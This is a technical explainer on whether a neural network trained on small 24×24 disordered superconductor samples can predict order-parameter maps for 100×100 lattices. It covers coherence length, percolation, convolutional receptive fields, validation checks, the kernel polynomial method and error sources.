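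In the study, the coupling is 0.25 and the attraction is 2, so γ is 0.125. Near the critical temperature of the system without disorder, the largest order parameter was 0.365 in the disordered band and 0.085 in the clean one, in units of t. Of the clean band's 0.085, the copied part accounts for 0.125 × 0.365, or about 0.046, which leaves roughly 0.04 for the glue. The disordered band had almost no pairing between islands. The clean band's stiffness closely followed the square of the glue and vanished only when pairing did, so the local and global critical temperatures coincided.

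Random impurities raised the critical temperature to about 1.8 times its value in the same system without disorder, and correlated impurities raised it to about 1.9 times. Regular stripes of impurities gave a factor of 1.6 and a chessboard pattern 2.2. These gains need careful reading because the researchers chose the disorder to roughly double the local critical temperature of the disordered band. The calculation then shows that coupling to a clean band can extend that gain to the whole sample. The stiffness calculation leaves out thermal fluctuations, and the researchers advise caution in interpreting it when disorder is strong.

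### What a small sample leaves out

Whether a sample is large enough depends on its width compared with the coherence length. The published studies differ a good deal in this respect:

| Study | Width of sample (sites) | Coherence length without disorder (sites) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Role of Spatial Amplitude Fluctuations in Highly Disordered s-Wave Superconductors*, U = 4t | 12 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
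| Ghosal and colleagues, U = 1.5t | 24 | 10 | 2.4 |
| Neverov and colleagues, disordered band | 32 | 4 | 8 |
| Neverov and colleagues, clean band | 32 | 6 | 5.3 |

The 24×24 sample is the smallest of the four relative to its coherence length, even though it is larger than the 12×12 one. Disorder helps somewhat by shortening the coherence length, which fell from 4 sites to about 2 in the two-band study. Still, Ghosal and colleagues could not reach much weaker attractions, where the coherence length grows exponentially, and they acknowledge that they did not study in detail how sample size affected their results. The announcement of the MIPT network doesn't give the strength of the attraction, so readers can't calculate the ratio of sample size to coherence length for its training samples from the announcement alone.

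Larger calculations suggest that sample size matters. Stosiek and colleagues report islands over a wide range of conditions and, for the first time, on scales considerably larger than the spacing between sites. They also argue that such islands weaken the stiffness and so make superconductivity across the whole sample less stable.

If islands are 10 sites wide and 5 sites apart, each needs a patch of about 15×15 sites. A 24×24 sample has room for two or three patches, and a 100×100 sample for about 44. A roughly square island covers 17% of the small sample and 1% of the large one, so shifting a single island can noticeably change any average taken over the small sample.

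Joining opposite edges, as these studies do, causes another problem, because the sample then behaves like an endless material in which the same square of defects repeats. The gap between our island and its nearest copy is only 14 sites in the 24-site sample, compared with 90 in the 100-site sample. No two sites in the small sample are more than 12 apart along either axis, so we can't check whether phases stay aligned over 30 or 40 sites. The sample's width also limits the size of the high- and low-energy regions in correlated disorder.

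Small samples also miss rare arrangements of defects. If half the sites hold impurities at random, the chance that a given 4×4 patch has none is 1 in 65,536. A 24×24 sample contains 0.009 such clean patches on average, and a 100×100 sample contains 0.15. Solving 5,200 small samples takes as much computation as solving one large one, and together they would contain about 46 clean patches. A network could therefore learn from small samples how the order parameter behaves around a rare but compact feature, but not how two such features 40 sites apart affect each other.

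Averages over samples can also be slow to converge. *Enhancement of Superconductivity in the Fibonacci Chain* (2023) calculated critical temperatures for a row of sites whose energies follow an ordered pattern that never repeats. Different versions of the chain had similar critical temperatures when the attraction was strong, but the critical temperature became extremely sensitive to the version when the attraction was weak. A one-dimensional chain is very different from a disordered film, but weak attraction is also where the coherence length is longest and small samples are least reliable.

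Percolation causes an error that no amount of averaging removes. Treat the small sample as a two-by-two grid of patches, each superconducting with probability p, and suppose that current can cross from left to right if both patches in the upper row or both in the lower row superconduct. The chance of a crossing is

1 − (1 − p²)²

At p = 40% this gives 29%, and at p = 80% it gives 87%. A very large grid almost never has a crossing when p is below about 59%, and almost always has one when p is above it. The small sample therefore overstates the chance of superconductivity below this threshold and understates it above. Under the standard scaling law for two-dimensional percolation, the range of p where the outcome is uncertain is about a third as wide for a sample 100 sites wide as for one 24 sites wide. Solving thousands more small samples at p = 40% would only measure the 29% more precisely,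 when the correct answer for a large material is zero.

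## How a network trained on 24×24 atoms can be applied to larger samples

Averaging over small samples gives 29% because it treats each one as a complete piece of material. A network can avoid that error by learning how the defects around a site determine the order parameter there. A single 24×24 sample contains 576 examples of this relationship. The trained network can then predict the order parameter at every site of a large sample, and researchers can check whether a superconducting path crosses the resulting map. If the network predicts each patch correctly, it doesn't matter that crossings were misleadingly common in its training samples.

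Size transfer means applying a trained network to larger samples without retraining it. The case for it rests on four assumptions:

1. The order parameter at a site depends almost entirely on nearby defects.
2. The same rule connects defects to the order parameter at every site, in samples of every size.
3. The training samples contain surroundings like those in larger samples.
4. The network's operations work on a sample of any size.

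A designer can guarantee that the network's operations work on samples of any size, but whether its predictions remain accurate on larger samples depends on the superconductor and on the choice of training samples.

### What the announcement leaves out

www1.ru gives the two sample sizes and almost nothing else about the network. It doesn't describe the inputs and outputs, the arrangement of the layers, the number of training examples, the range of disorder and temperature, or any use of symmetry. It also doesn't give the loss function, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

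Hložný and colleagues cite the *Physical Review B* article in a short list of machine-learning methods for studying superconductivity. The article's subject therefore matches that of the announcement, which strengthens the link between the two. The citation gives no details of the network.

Some of the missing details would change what the result means. Seeing islands requires a map, but the map could show Δ_i, only its strength |Δ_i|, or some other quantity. Predicting Δ_i would include predicting its phase, which is awkward because phases are angles, and 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but very different numbers. Hložný and colleagues had this problem with an angle that describes a mixture of two kinds of pairing, so their network predicts the sine and cosine of twice the angle, which change smoothly around the full circle.

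The loss function matters too. For a map of N sites, a common choice is the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (predicted Δ_i − correct Δ_i)²

If the correct value of Δ_i is 0.15t on an island and 0.01t between islands, a 10% error on an island site adds 0.000225t² to the sum of squared errors, while predicting double the correct value between islands adds only 0.0001t². Training would therefore favor accuracy on the islands, although the weak links between them largely determine the stiffness of the sample. Researchers can correct for this by giving weak sites extra weight or by training on the logarithm of Δ_i, but the announcement doesn't mention either method.

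### Convolution and the receptive field

Convolution is the standard way to build a network that accepts grids of any size, but the announcement does not specify whether the MIPT network uses it.

A convolutional layer calculates a new number for each site from the old numbers at that site and its eight neighbours. If V(x, y) is the site energy in column x and row y, one 3×3 filter gives

h(x, y) = max(0, b + Σ w(a, c) V(x + a, y + c))

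where a and c each take the values −1, 0 and 1. Training adjusts the nine weights w and the offset b. The max replaces negative results with zero. Without a step like this, any stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum. Such a sum couldn't describe even the one-site example, where pairing vanishes both when the site energy is too high and when it is too low.

Real layers use many filters. A layer with 64 input maps and 64 output maps needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the grid. For a 100×100 sample, the computer applies the same filters at 10,000 sites instead of 576. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output sites, so it needs 331,776 weights to turn one 24×24 map into another and has none for the extra sites in a larger sample.

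The receptive field is the part of the input that can affect the output at one site. With 3×3 filters, it is 3 sites across after one layer. The second layer combines values that already depend on their neighbours, so it widens the field to 5 sites. If nothing else widens the field, L layers make it 2L + 1 sites across. Eleven layers therefore cover 23 sites, which fits within a 24-site sample. A twelfth would widen the field to 25 sites, and because opposite edges of the training samples are joined, the first and last columns of the field would always be the same column. In a larger sample they are different columns, so the network could learn to rely on a match that exists only in the training samples.

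How the network treats the edges matters even with fewer layers. Many networks fill the space beyond the edge with zeros. With 11 layers, these zeros would affect every site within 11 sites of an edge, which in a 24×24 sample is all but the 4 in the middle. In a 100×100 sample, 6,084 of the 10,000 sites would be unaffected, and the network would have been trained on almost no sites like these. This is easy to fix by making the filters wrap round the edges, as the electrons do.

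The width of 23 is also an upper limit, because distant sites usually have much less influence than near ones. There are 9¹¹, or about 31 billion, paths back through the 11 layers from an output site to the input, and only one ends at a given corner of the field. If all the weights were equal, 96% of the influence along each axis would come from sites no more than 5 away. Training can change these proportions, but it doesn't guarantee that a deep network will make good use of its whole field.

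Some common operations run on a grid of any size, but their effect depends on that size. The network that Hložný and colleagues built reduces its internal maps to 7×7 cells before it gives an answer. Each cell would be about 3 sites wide on a 24×24 grid and about 14 on a 100×100 grid. This loss of detail may be harmless for identifying a type of pairing, but a map of Δ_i needs a value at every site.

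### How far away a defect still matters

The order parameter probably depends mainly on nearby defects, because in a system of many electrons, what happens at one point depends little on distant changes as long as the chemical potential stays fixed. The physicist Walter Kohn called this general principle nearsightedness.

Nagai used this in a solver that has no neural network. The BdG matrix links each site only to its immediate neighbours, so multiplying by it once carries information one site further, much as a convolutional layer does. The solver builds its answer from repeated multiplications, and the work needed to find the pairing at one site doesn't depend on the size of the sample. Nagai used it to find a self-consistent solution for a quasicrystal, an ordered pattern that never repeats, with 143,806 sites, 14 times as many as in a 100×100 square. The calculation shows that a local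 method can solve the BdG equations on a large scale and that 10,000 sites could be handled without machine learning, although the quasicrystal was not a randomly disordered film.

Self-consistency extends the influence of a defect. In one pass of the loop, the defect changes the order parameter nearby, and each later pass carries the change a little further. The influence fades over roughly a coherence length, so applying the network to larger samples depends on how this length compares with the receptive field.

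A simple model gives an idea of the numbers. Assume that the effect of a defect at distance r falls off as exp(−r/ξ), where ξ is the coherence length, and that the site energies are independent of each other. The share of the variance of Δ_i that comes from defects beyond a distance R is then

(1 + 2R/ξ) exp(−2R/ξ)

For R = 11, the reach of an 11-layer network, the results are:

| Coherence length (sites) | Share of variance from beyond 11 sites | Typical error from ignoring it, relative to the spread of Δ_i |
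|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |

The lengths are those given earlier for the disordered band of the two-band model, with and without strong disorder, and for the 2001 study by Ghosal and colleagues. Real responses also oscillate with distance, so the table is only a rough guide. Still, the same network could work very well for one superconductor and poorly for another.

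Temperature can move a material from the top row to the bottom one. Near the critical temperature T_c, the coherence length grows roughly in proportion to 1/√(1 − T/T_c). At 96% of T_c it is about five times its low-temperature value, so a coherence length of 2 sites grows to 10. Applying the network to larger samples is therefore least reliable near the point where superconductivity disappears. Predictions in this range are needed to show when a material loses its conductive properties, as the announcement promises.

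A network trained with a squared-error loss predicts an average when it lacks the information that determines the answer. Suppose that defects outside the receptive field determine whether Δ_i at a site between two islands is zero or 0.1t, with equal chances. The prediction with the lowest expected error is 0.05t, a value the site never has. A map made this way is too smooth because it underestimates the highest values of Δ_i and overestimates the lowest, which can make the islands look better connected than they are.

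Adding layers would not solve the problem by itself. At distances beyond 12 sites, a 24×24 sample contains only copies of the same defects, so the training data can't be used to learn the separate effect of a more distant defect.

The "glue" in the two-band model depends on the average pairing across the whole sample, so a network with a small receptive field could learn the glue's typical strength but not how it differs between samples.

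Saraceni and Cantori offer some evidence that a network can work on larger systems despite long-range effects. They tested their network on a chain of quantum spins with random short-range couplings, then added a long-range term. The network stayed accurate in both cases as the chain grew. But errors can cancel in a total energy, whereas a map of Δ_i has to be right at every site, or at least at every site on the path that carries the current.

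### One rule for every site

Joining the edges gives a grid without special positions, so moving every defect three columns to the right shifts the map of Δ_i by the same amount. Convolution has this property because it uses the same weights everywhere. Real films have edges, where electrons have fewer neighbouring atoms to hop to, and a network trained on edgeless samples has no examples of what happens there.

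The more serious objection is that the self-consistency loop adjusts the chemical potential μ for the sample as a whole. Changing the defects in one corner therefore shifts μ, and with it the order parameter everywhere else. This breaks the condition in Kohn's principle. *Superconductivity at the three-dimensional Anderson metal-insulator transition* (2020) sets μ in the same way in its calculations for cubic grids.

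Raising every site energy by the same amount raises μ by that amount, so μ roughly follows the sample's average site energy. For independent energies between −t and t, the average over N sites varies from one sample to the next by about t/√(3N), which is 0.024t for a 24×24 sample and 0.006t for a 100×100 sample. Compared with site energies that range over 2t, a shift in μ of 0.024t is mild noise.

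Correlated disorder makes the problem worse. If the energies vary together in clusters of 25 sites, the sample has only a twenty-fifth as many independent values, and the variation is five times as large. In the small sample it is 0.12t, close to the order parameter of 0.153t that Ghosal and colleagues found without disorder. Two identical neighbourhoods in different training samples could then have noticeably different values of Δ_i, and a network that receives only the nearby site energies couldn't predict the difference.

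One solution is to give the network V_i − μ instead of V_i, but the researcher then needs to know μ for the large sample before using the network. If the network also predicted the number of electrons at each site, the researcher could find μ by trying a value, adding up the predicted electrons, and adjusting μ until the total is right. This would take several predictions instead of one, but would add little time if each takes seconds.

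The rule also changes with temperature, the strength of the attraction and the average number of electrons. The network is valid for only one combination of these values unless it receives them as inputs and its training examples cover a range of them.

The rule also needs a single correct answer for each arrangement of defects. *Enhanced, phase coherent, multifractal-like, two-dimensional superconductivity* (2019), which solves the BdG equations on square grids with the usual loop, reports a case where the loop found zero pairing but may have missed another solution. If training data contain such zeros, the network learns them as correct answers.

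### Surroundings that the training samples miss

No training set can contain every possible neighbourhood. If each site either holds an impurity or doesn't, a 23×23 field has 2⁵²⁹ possible arrangements, or about 10¹⁵⁹. Even a 5×5 patch has 33.5 million arrangements. Solving one large sample takes as much computation as solving 5,200 small ones. Those small samples contain three million 5×5 patches, so with random impurities at half the sites, they would include less than 9% of the possible patterns.

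A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn or a reflection, so almost every pattern has eight equivalent versions. If the network treats all eight alike, those three million patches cover about half of the possible patterns. A designer can build this symmetry into the filters or add rotated and reflected copies of each sample to the training set. Neither method requires new BdG solutions.

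Even so, the network must treat arrangements of impurities that were not in its training data like similar ones that were. This should work for typical arrangements, since moving one impurity at the edge of a patch usually has little effect at the centre. It is less reliable for extreme ones. *Enhanced, phase coherent, multifractal-like, two-dimensional superconductivity* found sizable spots where the order parameter was several times larger than without disorder. If only a few training samples contain such a spot, predicting it badly barely raises the average error. A large sample is more likely to contain one, and an island can form around a strong spot.

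A network trained on single defects may also fail on clusters of them. Hložný and colleagues, who calculated their wave patterns with one impurity at a time, expect the signs of the pairing type to survive when impurities are much further apart than the coherence length. With many impurities close together, the combined pattern approaches random speckle. They expect their network to remain reliable at identifying the type of pairing, but warn that its estimates of pairing strength, which a map of islands has to show, may be less accurate.

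A change in how the defects are arranged can also give the network inputs unlike its training data. Training data with only random defects would contain few neighbourhoods of the correlated kind that HSE University reported on. Training on both kinds would help, as long as the correlated regions fit into a 24×24 sample. It is safest to read the announcement's claim as covering only random defects.

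### Three earlier ways to reach larger systems

Other researchers had already built networks for disordered systems of varying size, but what they carried over from small systems to large ones differs.

Munoz-Bauza, Hamze and Katzgraber (2019), in *Learning to find order in disorder*, trained a convolutional network to recognise a spin glass, a magnetic state in which the tiny magnets on the atoms freeze in directions that look random. They designed the network to accept inputs of different sizes. It transfers the ability to recognise a state of matter from a texture with no visible pattern, and it gives one label for the whole sample. The work supports the idea that convolution can extract information from disorder. It doesn't test whether a network can give the right value at each of 10,000 sites, because a classifier can misjudge many places and still choose the correct label.

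*Renormalization-group-inspired neural networks for computing topological invariants* (2022) uses a very different method for disordered superconductors. Its base network handles only a 4×4 lattice, with three numbers for each site. It predicts the Chern number, an integer that describes the entire sample and counts the one-way channels along its edge. A second network turns a large lattice into a smaller one with the same Chern number. This step is repeated until the sample is small enough for the base network.

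The two-by-two grid of patches shows why repeated shrinking can work. At p = 40%, the block has a 29% chance of superconducting. Treating each block as a single patch and applying the crossing formula to four of them lowers the chance to 17%. Two more rounds lower it to 5% and then 0.6%, for a sample 16 patches wide. Starting from p = 80%, the same steps give 87%, 94%, 99% and 99.9%. The dividing line between falling and rising is 61.8%, close to the true threshold of about 59%. Applying the small-sample rule repeatedly therefore comes close to the right answer for a large sample, whereas averaging over two-by-two samples at p = 40% gives 29% however large the sample is.

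Shrinking therefore suits questions about the whole sample, such as whether current can cross it. Each step discards local detail, so the method doesn't produce a map of islands. It also needed a lot of training data, with the base network reaching 99.02% accuracy after training on 100 million disorder realizations. That was feasible because the lattice was tiny and the pairing strength was one of the inputs, which made the self-consistency loop unnecessary. At the illustrative 50 seconds per solution used earlier, 100 million self-consistent 24×24 samples would take one computer about 158 years.

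The closest match to a site-by-site map is *Large Scale Optimization of Disordered Hubbard Models through Tensor and Neural Networks* (2026). Its network predicts the site energies of a disordered lattice of interacting electrons, so the disorder is the output rather than the input. The paper argues that a network can work with a window just large enough to capture the most important local physics. Larger systems add corrections that should need fewer and fewer training samples and eventually become too small for the network to distinguish from noise. For very large systems, this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

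The researchers trained the network on samples of two sizes, with only a small number of 5×5 samples. They tested it on both sizes during training so that they could stop before it began to memorise the few 5×5 samples. Similarly, Saraceni and Cantori found that after training on small systems, their network needed only a small set of larger ones to predict the larger systems accurately.

The same approach would suit superconductors. With full diagonalization, solving 20 samples of 50×50 atoms would take about as much computation as solving 1,640 of 24×24. Adding a few 50×50 samples to the MIPT network's training set would let it learn from defects up to 25 sites away along each axis, if its receptive field was wide enough to include them.

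## How accurate and how large: testing the predictions

Larger solved samples are useful for testing as well as for training. The most direct test of size transfer is to solve the equations for some large samples and compare the solutions with the network's predictions for the same samples. www1.ru reports that the network produces predictions for samples of over 100×100 atoms, but it mentions no such comparison and gives no error figures.

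The group could run at least a partial test, because it had directly solved 100 disorder realizations on a 50×50 grid for an earlier study. That grid has 4.3 times as many atoms as a 24×24 training sample. If the network's error grew noticeably between these two sizes, that would be a reason to doubt its predictions for 100×100 grids.

The claim by www1.ru that the network makes predictions "in seconds" is easier to believe, and a rough count of multiplications supports it. The 11-layer example network from the previous section, with 64 filters per layer, needs about 3.3 billion multiplications for a 100×100 sample, which an ordinary laptop can do in about a second. One full diagonalization of the same sample takes at least 8 trillion, and the self-consistency loop needs many diagonalizations.

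### How much larger the samples are

A square 100 atoms on a side is 4.2 times as wide as one with 24 and has about 17 times as many atoms, so "hundreds of times larger" is wrong. Even 200 times as many atoms would require a square of about 340×340, and "over 100×100" would be an odd description of that size. Only the amount of computation grows by more than hundreds of times, as each full diagonalization takes about 5,200 times as much work.

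A seventeenfold increase is still large compared with some other work. *Scalable Simulation of Strongly Correlated Fermions with Neural Gaussian Tensor Networks* (2026) describes a method that builds a quantum state from small blocks, one for each site, and uses a neural network to adapt the blocks to the positions of the electrons. The researchers optimised it on a 16×16 lattice and then applied it, without further optimisation, to a 32×32 lattice, which has four times as many sites. It gave energies competitive with those of other methods.

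Energy is convenient to test in that kind of work because researchers can rank trial quantum states without knowing the right answer. The exact energy of a trial state can never be lower than the true lowest energy, so the state with the lower energy is the better approximation, at least by that measure. But the paper also warns that the pairing signal it found does not establish superconducting order over long distances. Establishing that would require calculations on larger lattices. A low energy is therefore weak evidence about whether superconductivity extends across the sample, and the same problem arises with a map of the order parameter.

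### What a small average error can hide

An average error of 1% in a predicted map is excellent if the error is spread evenly, but the same average can result from a serious mistake in a few places. In a 100×100 sample, for example, a wall of sites with almost no pairing, one site wide and running from top to bottom, contains 100 sites, or 1% of the sample. A network that fills the wall with ordinary pairing and gets everything else right misjudges only 1% of the sites, but those sites determine how well the left side connects to the right.

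If the link at the wall has a strength of 0.001 and the other 99 have a strength of 1, then by the earlier formula for links in series, a network that missed the wall would overstate the stiffness elevenfold. The network could also predict a wall where there is none. This example is oversimplified, since real walls are irregular and pairs can tunnel through thin ones, but weak places affect the stiffness far out of proportion to their number.

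The problem also gets worse as samples grow. A wall across a sample L sites wide contains L of its L² sites, or a share of 1/L, which is about 4% at 24×24, 1% at 100×100 and 0.3% at 340×340. The same average error is therefore less reassuring on a large sample than on a small one.

Better tests would measure quantities that depend on the connections. Researchers could compare the stiffness calculated from the predicted map with that from the directly solved map for each sample. They could report the error separately for the weakest tenth of sites. They could also count how often only one of the two maps has an unbroken path of strong pairing across the sample, although the count would depend on the cutoff between strong and weak pairing.

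A test of one quantity doesn't show whether the network predicts the others accurately. In a uniform superconductor, the energy gap is proportional to the order parameter. Stosiek found in *Disordered thin-film superconductors* that this relation breaks down with disorder. Even weak disorder leaves only a low correlation between the order parameter Δ_i at a site and the gap in the spectrum at that site. An accurate map of Δ_i therefore doesn't give the gap, which has to come from the BdG equations or from a network trained to predict it.

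### A check that needs no known answer

Researchers can use the equations to check a prediction for a sample that nobody has solved. A self-consistent solution does not change when it goes through the loop, so they can put the predicted order parameter into the BdG matrix, run a single pass and measure how much each Δ_i changes. A large change at a site means the prediction there is wrong.

The matrix also depends on the chemical potential and the average number of electrons at each site. If the network predicts only Δ_i, the researcher can first hold Δ_i fixed and run the loop until the other quantities converge. With full diagonalization, this takes several passes instead of one, but still fewer than solving from scratch.

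Unfortunately, a small change does not guarantee a small error. If each pass leaves a fraction r of the error in place, then

error ≈ change / (1 − r)

In the one-site example with U = 2, r is 0.36 when ξ = 0.6, and the error is only 1.6 times the change. When ξ = 0.9, r is 0.81 and the error is more than 5 times the change. At ξ = 1 the correct answer is zero, but one pass changes a prediction of 0.1 by only half a percent, to 0.0995. The check is therefore least sensitive where pairing has almost disappeared, which is also where a mistake can connect or separate two islands.

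A second pass gives a much better estimate of the error. At ξ = 0.9, the correct value is 0.436. If the network predicts 0.5, the first pass lowers this to 0.4856 and the second to 0.4749, changes of 0.0144 and 0.0108. The second change is 75% of the first, so the estimate of r is 0.75 and the estimated error is 0.0144/(1 − 0.75), or about 0.058, compared with a true error of 0.064. On a full lattice, the estimate would be rougher because different patterns of error shrink at different rates, but it would still be much better than using the first change alone.

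A network that predicted no superconductivity at all would pass this check perfectly, even where that was wrong, because if Δ_i is zero everywhere, it stays zero. Comparing energies can reveal the error. If a solution with pairing exists and has a lower energy, the solution with zero pairing is the wrong one.

The announcement does not indicate whether the researchers ran such a check. In the earlier illustration, one pass for a 100×100 sample takes almost an hour and a half. That is much longer than a prediction takes but much shorter than the three days needed for a full solution, and researchers would need to check only some of their samples.

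### How far direct calculations can go

A recent calculation by members of the same group was close in size to the few hundred atoms that the announcement gives as typical for a direct calculation. Neverov, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic study of the intermediate mixed state in intertype superconductors*, solved the equations on a grid of 31×31, or 961 sites. They studied how three vortices (thin threads of magnetic field that pass through a superconductor) arrange themselves. They call the grid relatively small and explain that making both the order parameter and the magnetic field converge takes a lot of computation.

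They also argue that the grid is large enough because it is wider than the coherence length, which limits finite-size effects. This argument is reasonable for their model, which has no random defects, but a disordered sample must also be large enough to contain many islands.

A few hundred atoms is typical, but larger systems are possible. The group itself used 50×50 grids, and Nagai's quasicrystal was much larger. The network's advantage at 100×100 is speed, since it could make thousands of predictions in the time a solver takes to find a handful of solutions.

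### The kernel polynomial method

Stosiek's large-scale solver uses the kernel polynomial method, which avoids calculating the waves. Full diagonalization finds every u_n and v_n, but the self-consistency loop uses them only to form a sum at each site, which the kernel polynomial method calculates directly.

Call the BdG matrix B. Now define f(B) as the matrix that has the same waves as B but has f(E_n), the probability that a wave is occupied, in place of each energy E_n. The order parameter at site i is then a single entry of this matrix:

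Δ_i = −U × (the entry of f(B) in the electron row and hole column of site i)

This is the same formula as before, because the waves of positive and negative energy come in matching pairs. The average number of electrons at the site comes from another entry, on the diagonal. What remains is to find these entries without diagonalizing B, which the method does as follows:

1. Divide B by a number s slightly larger than its highest energy, so that all the energies lie between −1 and 1. Call the result b.
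2. Approximate f by a sum of K polynomials. The usual choice is the Chebyshev polynomials, which start with p_0(x) = 1 and p_1(x) = x and continue with p_{m+1}(x) = 2x p_m(x) − p_{m−1}(x).
3. Take a list of 2N numbers, all zero except for a 1 at the hole entry of site i. Call it w_0, and multiply it by b to get w_1.
4. Continue with w_{m+1} = 2b w_m − w_{m−1}. This is the rule from step 2 with the matrix in place of x, so w_m is the result of applying the polynomial p_m to the starting list.
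5. At each step, write down the number at the electron entry of site i.
6. Multiply each of these numbers by the matching coefficient of f and by a damping factor, and add them up.
7. Do the same for every other site, and then return to the self-consistency loop with the new values.

The damping factors are the "kernel" in the method's name. One can see why they are needed in the one-site example with U = 2, ξ = 0.6 and Δ = 0.8. At zero temperature, f jumps from 1 to 0 at zero energy, and the sum for Δ becomes

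0.8 × (4/π) × (1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …)

The series adds up to 0.8, but the first four results are 1.02, 0.68, 0.88 and 0.74. Polynomials are smooth, so when the function has a sudden jump, a sum that stops early ripples around the answer. The damping factors suppress most of the ripples by gradually shrinking the later terms, but they also blur the result in energy, by about πs/K near zero energy. With s = 6t and K = 1,000, the blur is 0.019t, well below the order parameter of 0.153t that Ghosal and colleagues found without disorder. A weaker attraction gives a smaller order parameter, so it needs more terms.

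The saving comes from the zeros in the matrix. Each row has at most six nonzero entries, so one multiplication by b takes about 12N operations. With K steps for each of N sites, a pass costs about 12KN², compared with at least 8N³ for full diagonalization. For K = 1,000:

| Grid | Kernel polynomial method, operations per pass | Full diagonalization, operations per pass (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 4 billion | 1.5 billion |
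| 100×100 | 1.2 trillion | 8 trillion |
| 340×340 | 160 trillion | 12,400 trillion |

Full diagonalization takes several times the amount in the last column, so the two methods are roughly equal at 24×24, and there is little reason to change the method for the training samples. For the large samples, the polynomial method is faster, and its advantage grows with the number of sites. Dropping the distant parts of the list that barely affect the result can make it faster still. The work for each site then stops growing with the sample size, as in Nagai's solver.

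The calculations for different sites can also run at the same time. A thousand processors can each take ten sites of a 100×100 sample, which makes a single pass much quicker.

This independence would also let a researcher run the one-pass check on only part of a predicted map, such as the 100 sites that look most likely to connect or separate islands. In a 100×100 sample, recalculating Δ_i at those sites would take 1% of the work of a full pass, provided the electron numbers and the chemical potential are already known.

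Stosiek's summary of the work gives no lattice sizes for the solver, but a solver of this kind is the fair comparison for the MIPT network's speed. The network would still need far less computation for a single prediction, with 3.3 billion operations against 1.2 trillion for just one pass of the solver. Its advantage would shrink if the computation for the training data were included. If producing the training set took as much computation as one large solution by full diagonalization, that would equal at least seven large solutions by the polynomial method.

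### Letting a conventional solver finish

Researchers can combine the network's speed with the solver's reliability by using the network's prediction as the starting guess for the self-consistency loop. The solver then corrects the prediction until the equations hold to the usual tolerance. If the prediction is poor, the calculation takes longer but can still reach the right answer.

Crocoll, Döding and colleagues (2026), in *GLENN*, tried this on the Ginzburg–Landau equations, which describe a superconductor on a larger scale than the BdG equations and don't follow individual electrons. The order parameter in this theory is a complex function u(x), scaled so that |u|² is 1 where superconductivity is at full strength and 0 where there is none. In the simpler version that the researchers tested first, the magnetic field is fixed and the material settles into the state that minimises the energy

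E(u) = ½ ∫ ( |(i/κ)∇u + Au|² + ½(1 − |u|²)² ) dx

A describes the magnetic field. The first term adds energy where u varies from place to place in a way that doesn't fit the field, and the second adds energy where |u| differs from 1. The number κ is a property of the material. Larger values allow more and smaller vortices, which makes the lowest-energy state harder to find.

Unlike the MIPT network, the GLENN network trains without solved examples. It takes a position in the sample and a value of κ, and returns u at that position. The loss function is the energy, so training adjusts the network until the energy of its output is as low as possible. This would take much more computation with the BdG equations, because calculating the energy of one predicted map requires the energies of all the waves.

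After training, the researchers transferred the output to a conventional solver. It uses the finite element method, which divides the sample into small pieces and represents u by a simple polynomial on each. The solver moves downhill in energy, step by step, until a step lowers the energy by less than 10⁻¹². For comparison, the researchers also started the solver from five guesses that they chose by hand. The table gives the lowest energy that each approach reached with the fixed field, using two trained networks:

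| κ | Solver with hand-chosen guesses | Network alone | Network followed by solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10459 | 0.10460 | 0.10459 |
| 25 | 0.06484 | 0.06523 | 0.06450 |
| 50 | 0.04141 | 0.04216 | 0.04141 |
| 75 | 0.03448 | 0.03212 | 0.03162 |
| 100 | 0.03092 | 0.02610 | 0.02605 |

Starting the solver from the network's prediction always worked at least as well as starting it from the best hand-chosen guess, and at κ = 100 the resulting energy was 16% lower. The network helped because the energy has many local minima, arrangements of vortices that no small change can improve. The starting point determines which minimum the solver reaches, and the network provided better starting points.

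A small error in energy can hide misplaced vortices. At κ = 50, the energy of the network's prediction alone was within 2% of the best value. The overall pattern and the approximate number and size of the vortices were right, but some vortices were out of place until the solver moved them.

The results were less one-sided when the researchers let the magnetic field respond to the superconductor. At κ = 100, the combination beat the best hand-chosen guess by less than 0.02%. They then trained five networks more quickly, each from a different random start. At κ = 100, only one of the five led to a lower energy than the best hand-chosen guess, and the worst ended 1.7% above it. On an L-shaped sample, all five beat the hand-chosen guesses at every κ except 10, where they tied. But the researchers trained those networks from scratch for the new shape, so GLENN is not evidence for size transfer.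 GLENN also models a material without random defects.

The network also did not reliably save time. At κ = 50, the solver needed 4,034 and 4,090 steps from two of the hand-chosen guesses, which led to the same energy as the combination. It needed 7,483 and 7,961 steps from the two networks' predictions. Reaching the lowest energy at κ = 100 took 24,568 steps, or about one and a half to two days at 5 to 7 seconds per step, on top of 6.5 hours of training on 16 graphics processors. Crocoll and colleagues see no clear advantage for either approach in the number of steps, but they found signs that a little extra training for one particular κ can reduce it.

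With the BdG equations, a better first guess would probably mainly save passes, since Ghosal and colleagues got the same solution from different first guesses. The number of passes saved depends on how quickly the loop converges. In the one-site example, a guess ten times closer to the answer saves about 2 passes at ξ = 0.6 and about 11 at ξ = 0.9. The saving is larger where pairing is weak, but a network's guess is also likely to be worse there, at least in relative terms.

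If a good initial guess from the network reduced the number of passes for a 100×100 sample from 50 to 10, the illustrative three-day calculation would take about 14 hours with full diagonalization, and less with the polynomial method. Researchers would lose the promised answer in seconds, but their solution would no longer depend on the network's accuracy. The difference between the first guess and the final map would also directly measure the network's error on a large sample.

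## What the predictions say about real materials

Refining a prediction with a conventional solver can remove most of the network's error. The result is an accurate solution of the BdG equations for a model lattice, but a real film can still behave differently.

### Three kinds of error

For anything an experiment can measure, such as a critical temperature, the difference between the measured value and the prediction splits into three parts:

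measured − predicted = (measured − exact) + (exact − BdG) + (BdG − predicted)

The network's error is the difference between its prediction and the BdG value, which comes from the self-consistent equations. The mean-field error is the difference between the BdG value and the exact value, which a perfect solution of the lattice model would give with all fluctuations included. The model's error is the difference between the exact value and the measured one. It comes from everything the lattice model leaves out, such as the long-range repulsion between electrons and the chemistry of actual defects.

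More training data can bring the network closer to the BdG solutions but can't correct errors in those solutions, because every training example is a BdG solution. More data can even make a prediction worse. If the BdG critical temperature of a film is 3 K too high and the network's value is 1 K below the BdG one, the prediction is 2 K too high, while a perfectly trained network's would be 3 K too high. Because the two errors can partly cancel, agreement with a single experiment is weak evidence that the method works.

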